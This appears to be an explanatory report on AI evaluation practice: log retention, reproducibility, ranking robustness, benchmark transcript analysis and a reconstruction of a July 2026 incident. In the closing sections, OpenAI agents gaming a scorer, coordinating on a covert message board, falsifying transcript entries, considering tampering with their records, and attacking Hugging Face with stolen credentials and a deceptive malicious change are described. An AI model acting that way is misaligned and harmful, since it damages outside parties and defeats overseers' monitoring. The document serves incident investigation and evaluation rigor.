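Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer where harm is more likely or more severe, for example when an agent gives financial advice or can make purchases. This is the best available compromise, but it depends on someone noticing the incident before the logs are deleted. The skeptical reader complained 92 days after the journalist's question. Under a 30-day limit, the record would have been deleted two months before the complaint.

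The newspaper could set different periods for different parts of the log:

| Part of the log | Default period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of prompts, tools and scaffold, with change logs | Five years | They contain almost no personal data and explain old incidents |
| Times, model names and errors, without user codes | Two years | They show when a fault began |
| Full conversations | Six months | Most complaints should arrive by then |
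| Emails sent and other outside actions | Two years | Their effects may appear late |
| Anything under a hold | Until the investigation or lawsuit ends | Deletion could destroy evidence |

A complaint, a safety alert or a letter from a lawyer should trigger a hold, which must stop deletion in the main log, in backups and, where possible, at the provider, which may delete its own copy after 30 days. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence can begin as soon as a party should expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can order measures to make up for lost electronic evidence, but can tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. One named person should be responsible for each hold and for ending it, or the held records will end up being stored permanently.

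Redaction works best on a copy. For an incident report, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping the complete log for investigators and sharing either a redacted version or only the less sensitive parts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user. Before releasing a redacted copy, the newspaper can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the original to answer the investigator's question using only that copy. In the deposit case, the copy could leave out the tenant's name and medical details, but it would be useless without the state, the tool's result and the date of the tool's data.

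Restricting the full log to investigators protects users, but it means the public must trust people whose work it can't check. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that private analyses don't reliably lead to public accountability, and suggest releasing some incident data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies. The newspaper could publish the number of incidents, their causes and the corrections it made, and let an outside auditor check a random sample against the full records. It should also log every time someone opens a conversation, because employees can misuse the archive too.

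## Publishing an evaluation that others can check

After a year of monthly runs, the newspaper has 2,400 answers to its 200 housing questions and a chart that shows the advice improving. Others can check the chart only if the newspaper publishes much more alongside it. Even researchers who share their code often leave out something essential.

### How often other teams can repeat a study

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The researchers got five of the 18 studies to run, partly reproduced two of them, and could not reproduce the other three.

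The team took its definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which calls a computational result reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials it develops entirely on its own. Neither definition quite fits an old study of a commercial model that has since changed, so Angermeir and colleagues use the two words interchangeably for their own five attempts, all of which were reruns.

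The team ran each study up to 30 times, or until the cost approached $500, and estimated a range that covered 95 percent of the results. A published figure counted as reproducible if it fell inside that range. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 runs, the team never got more than 56 percent. The paper did not specify a version of GPT-4, so the team used "gpt-4-0613". Nobody can tell from the rerun whether the original figure was wrong or came from a different version.

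A match can also mean little when the range is wide. In a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws, the published precision (the share of the model's warnings that were correct) was 75.2 percent. That fell inside the team's range of 53 to 81 percent, but so would a published figure of 55 or 80 percent.

The causes of failure were mostly ordinary:

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| No code or data | 35 of 85 |
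| Code or data too incomplete to use | 15 of 85 |
| No temperature in the paper | 56 of 85 |
| Only a general name for the model, such as "ChatGPT" | 8 of 85 |
| No exact model version in the code | 10 of 18 |
| Missing files | 6 of 18 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of other software | 6 of 18 |
| Errors in the code | 5 of 18 |
| Retired model | 5 of 18 |

Model retirement was the only cause specific to commercial models, and the only one that better documentation could not have prevented. ACM awards a badge to papers whose materials reviewers consider reusable, but a year later half of the papers with that badge no longer met its requirements.

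The study covers only two conferences and one provider. If anything, the sample favors well-documented papers, because the team took papers from the second conference only if they had a badge.

### How firm a ranking is

An evaluation that others can run may still support much weaker conclusions than its results table suggests. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and sent each prompt two to five times. Sarkar scored agreement between two runs by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If one run lists rules A, B, C and D and another lists A, B, C and E, three of the five distinct items are on both lists and the score is 0.6.

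The models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. At least two runs disagreed in 72 percent of the model-prompt combinations, although most of the rules were marked in the text and the model only had to copy them.

Sarkar then sorted the models by score and tested how much the order depended on which prompts happened to be in the test:

1. Draw 22 prompts at random from the 22 in the test, returning each one before drawing the next. Some prompts come up several times and others not at all.
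2. Recalculate every model's average on the same draw, so that an easy draw doesn't favor one model over another.
3. Sort the models again.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each model keeps its original position.

| Position | Model | Prompts completed | Score | Kept its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
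| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The table reliably identifies the least consistent model, but not the most consistent one. The model in first place had completed only three prompts, and about 4 percent of the draws included none of those three, so Sarkar had to discard those draws.

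The order also depended on which measurement Sarkar used for prompts tested in more than one session, a choice that few readers would notice. Under another reasonable rule for choosing, four of the eight rows changed and minimax-m2.7 rose from sixth place to fourth. The ranking does not measure accuracy. The model in third place was more consistent than the one in fourth but found only 84 percent of the marked rules, while the fourth found 94 percent.

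Some rankings do pass this test. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge compared research proposals by four models, and the order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws. That study had 1,200 comparisons, and its models were further apart. The researchers had also set aside 250 comparisons in which the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when the proposals swapped places. Even if all 250 were counted in the way least favorable to the ranking, the top two models would stay above the bottom two, but the order within each pair could change.

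Suppose the newspaper tests three models, and they get 31, 34 and 58 of the 200 questions wrong. If the models make their mistakes independently, the third would come last in nearly every sample of 200 questions, but the first would beat the second in only about two samples out of three. The newspaper could report that the third model did worst, but should call the other two a tie.

Sarkar's ranking also went out of date quickly. When Sarkar checked the models again on August 17, 2026, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight, including the top two. Sarkar describes this as a loss within ten weeks, roughly the time between the last measurements and the check, but the provider had withdrawn all four on July 15, about five weeks after the measurements ended.

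The paper also gives a larger figure, ten models gone out of fifteen, because it counts every model that Sarkar named:

| Role in the study | Models | Gone by August 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 8 | 4 |
| Tried, but with too few results to rank | 2 | 2 |
| Tested later as possible substitutes | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

Nobody can now repeat the study on the service Sarkar used. But Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs, so others can still repeat much of the analysis on those.

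### What to publish

The newspaper can avoid most of these problems with a procedure that adds little work if it starts before the first run:

1. Name the provider and the exact snapshot, and give the date of every run. If the program used an alias, state which snapshot the alias pointed to.
2. Publish the raw outputs, with the full inputs and settings. Include refusals, errors and repeated attempts.
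3. Publish the scoring rules and the code, with the version of every piece of software it needs. Ask someone outside the project to run it on a clean computer.
4. Run every question several times and give an interval for each score.
5. Report how often each model keeps its rank, and whether another reasonable way of combining the data changes the order.
6. Put at least one open-weight model through the same test and keep a copy of its weights.

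The open-weight model in the last step provides a fixed reference point. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) tested how well models judge the intensity of emotion in videos, including recordings of parliamentary debates. Licht included open-weight models as well as Google's Gemini because closed models are less transparent and make results harder to reproduce.

Suppose a colleague repeats the newspaper's test in 2028. The stored model again gets 70 questions wrong, while the hosted model has gone from 40 wrong to 25. The colleague can be fairly sure that the hosted model or something around it has changed. If both models' results had improved by a similar amount, the colleague should suspect a difference in the questions or the scoring. An anchor can't make a retired model available again, and Angermeir and colleagues did not test whether including one makes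 a study easier to reproduce. About half of the papers they examined had no open model for comparison.

Publishing raw outputs is the most valuable step, because people can still use them after every hosted model in the study is gone. Ballı's July 2026 study of AI judges includes a log of about 17,800 model calls, from which anyone can regenerate every number in the paper without paying for new calls.

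The same study shows why someone also has to read the outputs. The judges had to choose between a correct answer and a false one. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 96 percent of the time in English but only 64 percent in Turkish. This gap came from a mistake in the settings. Ballı had let one model write only five tokens for each false Turkish answer, so the judge was often comparing a full answer with a fragment. Increasing the number of questions from 50 to 500 had not exposed the mistake, because the gap stayed about the same.

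None of Ballı's statistical checks revealed this fault. It was in the data, so rerunning the flawed analysis would have produced the same gap. Ballı found the fault by reading the answers, and now recommends reading 15 to 20 raw outputs from each condition before calculating anything.

Others can check only part of Rahman's (2026) *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*. Rahman made 720 calls to GLM-5.2 to see how a multi-step system copes with missing or contradictory evidence. Rahman released files that let others recheck the counts, tables and intervals, but openly states that they leave out the raw prompts and responses. Of the 713 responses that Rahman kept, 243 failed a format check. Outsiders can confirm that number, but without the raw responses they can't find out whether the model misunderstood the task or, as in Ballı's study, ran out of tokens.

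### Why agent scores need transcripts

For a housing question, the raw output is a paragraph that a reader can compare with the statute. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) record only whether it passed or failed. It may have passed because it found the answer online, or failed because the grading program had a bug. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators therefore have to examine the transcripts of the agent's steps.

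They demonstrate this on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent works for an airline's customer service and talks to a simulated customer. The score estimates how often an agent would complete the same task five times out of five. Thirteen models averaged 20.8 percent. The researchers then examined the transcripts and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official solution conflicted with the airline policy the agent had been told to follow. Others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or the grading. The models averaged 40.0 percent on the remaining 25 tasks.

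The doubling needs careful interpretation because the researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. The two averages imply a score of only 1.6 percent on the removed tasks, so removing them was bound to raise the average. But the researchers also checked each task by hand, and a task with a wrong solution can't measure an agent's ability.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the transcripts also showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

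Kirgis and colleagues collected other scores that transcripts had overturned or cast doubt on:

- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by the evaluator METR, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 16 percent too low.
- CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of answers. This made Claude Opus 4.5's score 17 percent too low.
- Some coding agents passed by looking up later versions of the software they were supposed to fix.

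*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's review of 6,390 transcripts found a model that had refused about 30 percent of its tasks. A low score for that model would partly reflect its refusals as well as its ability. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The audit found that the graders were wrong often enough to matter, but it did not cover runs marked as passes, so it doesn't show how often graders err in the agent's favor.

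Published transcripts can even let an outsider correct a score without running a model. Liu (2026) did this for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. HAL's creators include Kapoor and Narayanan, who had found the flaw in the prime-number test of GPT-4. HAL included results for nine models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for that benchmark and one for general use. On 41 of the tasks, the general scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower, which suggested that a general-purpose agent's flexibility substantially reduces its performance.

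Liu found that the grader ran only if a conversation ended in one of a few ways. It had graded 98 percent of the specialized scaffold's conversations but only 51 percent of the general one's. HAL had stored the ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the saved conversations, the general scaffold's score rose from 30 to 43 percent, which closed the gap between the two scaffolds.

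Much of that gain came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up. On those tasks, the rule passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, even if it did nothing useful. On tasks that required a change to the database, the score rose only from 28 to 33 percent. Still, HAL had recorded some tasks as failures that the agent had solved.

The transcripts also contained errors. To work out the correct result, the grader carried out the official solution in the same environment as the agent, and HAL saved the grader's actions as if they were the agent's. This affected 68 percent of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed it performing the whole official solution. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within about five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. By early November 2026, they had not corrected the stored numbers.

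Liu recommends a few easy safeguards. Evaluators should publish the share of runs that the grader graded, label every action with who performed it, and state the grader's version. The version matters because people sometimes regrade old transcripts with new code. A newer grader for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

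Reading transcripts takes a lot of work, and evaluators who give the job to another AI model have to account for that model's mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and advise evaluators to write a precise rule for what the model should look for, then compare its labels with human labels on transcripts that weren't used to develop the rule.

### Shared formats and official guidance

Other people can check transcripts more easily if their software can read them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for running evaluations, saves each run as a log with the messages and the score for every test item. Kirgis and colleagues want programs that record or analyze transcripts to be able to read one another's files.

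Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four parts. For one of the newspaper's runs, they might contain:

| Part | The newspaper's entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The newspaper's own test, with a link to its code |
| Model | Full snapshot name; hosted API |
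| Settings | Temperature 0.7; no web search |
| Results | 40 of 200 answers wrong; lower is better |

The format makes the answer to each question optional, so an entry with every required field filled in may still be useless for a replay. One published version requires the time when someone retrieved the result, but not the time of the evaluation. The newspaper should include both the answers and the evaluation time.

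On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31. The voluntary guidance is mainly for technical staff and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December.

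A second document, NIST AI 800-3, measures uncertainty with statistical models that can separate differences between AI models from differences between questions. It illustrates them with 22 AI models and three benchmarks. NIST says this approach is more precise than current techniques in many cases.

In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own advice on automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The advice does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, for problems specific to testing agents. Evaluators therefore do not yet have a complete standard to follow. The procedure above is stricter than those used in most published studies, but no authority requires it.

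### When the tested model is not the released one

An evaluation that follows every step of that procedure can still mislead people if they can't use the model it tested. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score, which put Maverick in second place, came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the weights it released.

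Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, but people who saw only the ranking had little reason to suspect that they could not download the second-place model. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the questions, answers and votes, so readers could see the long, chatty, emoji-filled answers that had won so many votes. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

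Because Meta had released the weights, anyone could test the public version. Outsiders can check much less about a closed model. Sarkar points out that an evaluator who requests a model by name can't verify which weights produced the response. Companies also often test a model before its release, and may change it or its system prompt in between.

An evaluator who receives early access to a model should repeat at least part of the evaluation on the public endpoint after release, and publish both sets of answers. Others can then check for differences with the statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed for comparing endpoints. If the evaluator can't repeat the evaluation, the headline should name the pre-release version, because people who quote the score won't include a footnote.

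The newspaper has a milder form of the same problem. It tests a snapshot through the API, while most tenants use ChatGPT. The chart should therefore be labeled with the snapshot's name, not "ChatGPT".

### When publishing the outputs would leak the test

The strongest reason not to publish everything is that the questions and answers could end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Agents with web access can look up the answers without having been trained on them. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that found solutions to hacking exercises in blog posts, and others that opened a benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face.

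HAL encrypts its transcripts and publishes a script that decrypts them, which let Liu read them. The encryption keeps the text away from programs that copy web pages indiscriminately, but it doesn't stop a company from deliberately running the script. Kirgis and colleagues prefer to remove sensitive details and give independent evaluators controlled access. This protects the test better, but everyone else has to trust those evaluators.

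Another solution is for a neutral organization, such as NIST, to keep the test. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation program gives models "blind data", which developers are not meant to use for training. The program starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Such a test is harder to game, but the public can't inspect the questions. Outsiders discovered that every number in the GPT-4 test was prime by inspecting its questions.

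The newspaper could publish 100 of its questions with all the answers, keep the other 100 private, and have a hash of the private ones timestamped before the first run. Suppose a model makes 29 errors on each half, and its successor makes 10 on the published half and 24 on the private half. The published questions have then probably leaked, and the newspaper should rely on the private result. When the series ends, it can release the private half, and readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody replaced the difficult questions.

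The newspaper sends the private questions to the provider every month, so they are not completely secret. The newspaper should use an account whose data the provider has agreed not to train on, and keep a copy of that agreement with the results.

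## Reconstructing an incident from the records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, mostly from saved transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

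The incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into test programs through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. On July 7 and 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a software store they all used, and many looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

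### Agreeing on the scope

On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later.

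On August 5, a week after the agreement, OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the break-in to its own systems had continued after July 13. Both were outside the scope of the agreement, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

Publishing the list of exclusions helps readers interpret what is missing from the report. For example, the report doesn't discuss whether agents used the board to attack targets unrelated to Hugging Face. Without the list, a reader might conclude that the investigators looked for such attacks and found none.

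### Getting the records

The investigators had planned one visit of two days. They ended up making three visits, with six days on site in all.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | At first, about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later, about 200 more transcripts and the full board | A draft without confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, and the full board | Evidence that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
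| August 15–16 | Another 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set | A nearly complete set of about 1,300 |

The board had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Joining the fragments left just over 70,000 messages and files. Anyone comparing accounts of the incident needs to know which total each one uses, because the two differ by a factor of 17.

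OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws the agents had exploited. This is a sensible way to understand a break-in quickly, but it finds only what the searcher knows to look for. It also makes the sample nearly useless for estimating how common the attack was, because agents that used the board without attacking anyone are less likely to be included.

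For the August 15 visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address. This gave 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Because the rule did not depend on whether an agent had attacked Hugging Face, the investigators could use these transcripts to estimate how many of the board's users had done so.

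With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues could also trace almost any message to its author and work out how the agents' joint projects had developed. They learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others, not a stage in one of those projects as they had thought. They also discovered that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although all the cases they found were small and obvious.

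The investigators also needed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. The agents' reasoning is full of plans to get past a check on how they had solved their tasks, so someone with only the transcripts would probably assume that OpenAI had run such a check. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI never did. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, and could simply have submitted them.

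### Testing whether the records were complete

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators compared them with the message board, a separate record of the same events. If they were complete, every message should have a transcript that shows an agent writing it. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each one.

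In the first version of this test, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent traced only three of them to any of the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent.

Three out of 15 has a wide 95 percent Wilson interval, from 7 to 45 percent. Even at 45 percent, most of the attack would have been missing, so the small test was enough to show that the investigators needed more transcripts. The larger test, with an interval of about 20 to 30 percent before OpenAI's allowance for missed matches, gave a much better idea of how many more they needed.

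After the third visit, the investigators repeated the test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
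| Found an agent whose program probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. The four middle rows total seven messages, but the report's text gives six, which would make the overall total 100. The error hardly affects the result, and outsiders can spot it only because the investigators published the counts.

According to the figures in the text, the AI agent found the exact action for 93 of 100 messages (interval 86 to 97 percent) and at least a likely author for 99 (94.6 to 99.8 percent). Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 percent of it. Both estimates are plausible, but the first is slightly stronger than this sample alone can support. Three failures in 300 messages would have given an interval of 97 to 99.7 percent.

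The test also gives more weight to agents that posted more. Suppose 50 agents had posted one message each and OpenAI had no transcripts from any of them. They would account for less than 0.1 percent of the messages, and a sample of 100 would have about an 8 percent chance of including one of their messages. The set could therefore include the agents that posted nearly all the messages and still lack one that mattered.

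The test also cannot reveal messages that agents had deleted from the board. To find those, an investigator would look on the board for posts that appear in the transcripts, but failed posts would complicate the search. When Wijk and colleagues listed messages from the transcripts for another purpose, they got about 110,000, far more than the board contained. They think most of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post. They also searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages, and found none that succeeded.

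Agents sometimes communicated outside this board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 percent of the messages agents exchanged through the software store. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. The estimate also excludes files that agents shared through other services.

### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The investigators therefore estimated these times from points where an agent happened to see the date or time, for example when it checked the date on its computer or received a dated reply from a website.

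Between two entries with known times, they assumed that every entry took the same amount of time. Suppose a clock shows 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:30 at entry 160. Entry 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10. But if the agent spent 20 of those 30 minutes waiting for one command after entry 120, the other 59 steps took only ten minutes, and the true time of entry 120 was about 14:03.

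To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from the others, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to occur in clusters, where estimating is easiest, so the test may understate the typical error for other times. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' known times were accurate to within seconds, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

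This is accurate enough for a timeline in hours:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI replaces the software store, erasing an earlier message board | OpenAI's statement |
| July 8, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main board | Board and transcripts |
| July 10, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | Transcripts |
| July 11, about 16:00 | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Transcripts |
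| July 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators | Transcripts; cause unknown |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents | Hugging Face's report and transcripts |

A reconstructed timeline is not always accurate enough to show who did something first. In one case, three agents appeared to have made a discovery before the agent whose version spread on the board. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier versions may have been harder for others to use, but that their own time estimates may also be wrong. If OpenAI had logged a start time for every action, Wijk and colleagues would not have had to estimate them.

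### What the records could not show

Some evidence was lost before the investigation began. Agents worked inside containers (isolated computing environments), and a container reset erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and the agent's memory of it. In one transcript, the agent finds messages it had posted and reasons that it doesn't remember sending them. Other transcripts end too early. In the completeness test, one message was dated 30 minutes after its author's transcript ended, and another two hours after.

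Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of these agents' activity after they had found the board. The calculation first gave 7.5 percent, which the investigators considered too high. Outsiders can't check the lower estimate because OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons and part of the method.

OpenAI's repair of the software store on July 6 also destroyed evidence. Agents had been leaving messages there since at least June 26, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the repair. Preserving the records early, including a copy of the old message board, would have let them compare it with the new one.

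The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the surviving board in any important way, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the software store. A hash of an earlier copy, held by someone else, would have let the investigators check.

The most serious gap was that the investigators could not rerun the main model. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could still analyze what the agents had written.

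This limits what anyone can conclude about causes. The investigators think impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI's report offers some support. According to Forlini, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. But a direct test would give the same model only solvable tasks, or tell it that the scorer ignores how it finds an answer, and see whether it still cheats. Locking the model away was a reasonable emergency measure. Afterward, OpenAI could have run it for the investigators on computers with no outside connection.

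### Relying on AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If a typical one had 5 million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would take about 280 hours to finish it and around 180 working years to finish all 1,300. Software could process the whole set once in about 16 minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators.

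The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, label behavior and write summaries. They searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to alert a human. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from some other searches.

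The answers also depended on how precisely the investigators worded their questions. A search with narrow criteria found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while looser searches put the share at about 50 percent.

The AI readers' bias in favor of the agents they were reading about is harder to correct. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description to one of Hugging Face's private projects. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

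GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 percent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they admit they might not have noticed. They believe a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

They are probably right on both points, but a future team could measure the problem. It could add 50 known examples of a behavior to the transcripts and count how many the AI readers find. If they found 45, their detection rate would be between 79 and 96 percent, and the team could use that range to adjust its counts. It could also have a model from another company read a random sample, because two unrelated models are less likely to miss the same things or favor the same agents.

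### Publishing on OpenAI's terms

METR did not take payment for the investigation. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the investigation's scope and terms, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The redactions still made the report harder to check. The investigators had given OpenAI more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They sent in their last major revision on August 19 and published on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its report, which they had not seen before then.

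According to Forlini, OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt the agents received. The investigators describe the instructions only in general terms, so an outsider who wanted to repeat the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still available, would have to guess the prompt.

Critics argued that three people with six days on site could not adequately investigate an incident of this size. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and excluded the most important questions, such as how the behavior had arisen in training. Some thought the investigators should have pressed for a wider scope once they learned that agents had been coordinating before July 7, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Others said nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite its authors back. They wanted a law to require the kind of access and editorial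 freedom that American air accident investigators have.

Wijk and colleagues explain their reasons in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

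The critics are right to question the investigation's independence. OpenAI controlled the scope, the data and the release of nonpublic details, and the investigators admit that they had future access in mind. But refusing these terms would have left the public with only OpenAI's account of its agents' behavior, and the investigators' report contains much that is unflattering to the company. OpenAI also confirmed that its first set of transcripts was inadequate and then supplied a much better one, which a company trying to hide what happened that week would be unlikely to do. Readers can reasonably trust the report's counts more than its tone. The report is not evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, because the investigators did not examine them.

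### What investigators need

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what it asked for, which was considerably more than the investigators got:

| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | No access to the main model |
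| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with small parts missing from most |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Trace the behavior to particular training runs | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

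METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report provided those facts within seven weeks of the attack. It does not replace the full investigation, and a second investigation would have to begin with the model and its training history, both of which OpenAI withheld.

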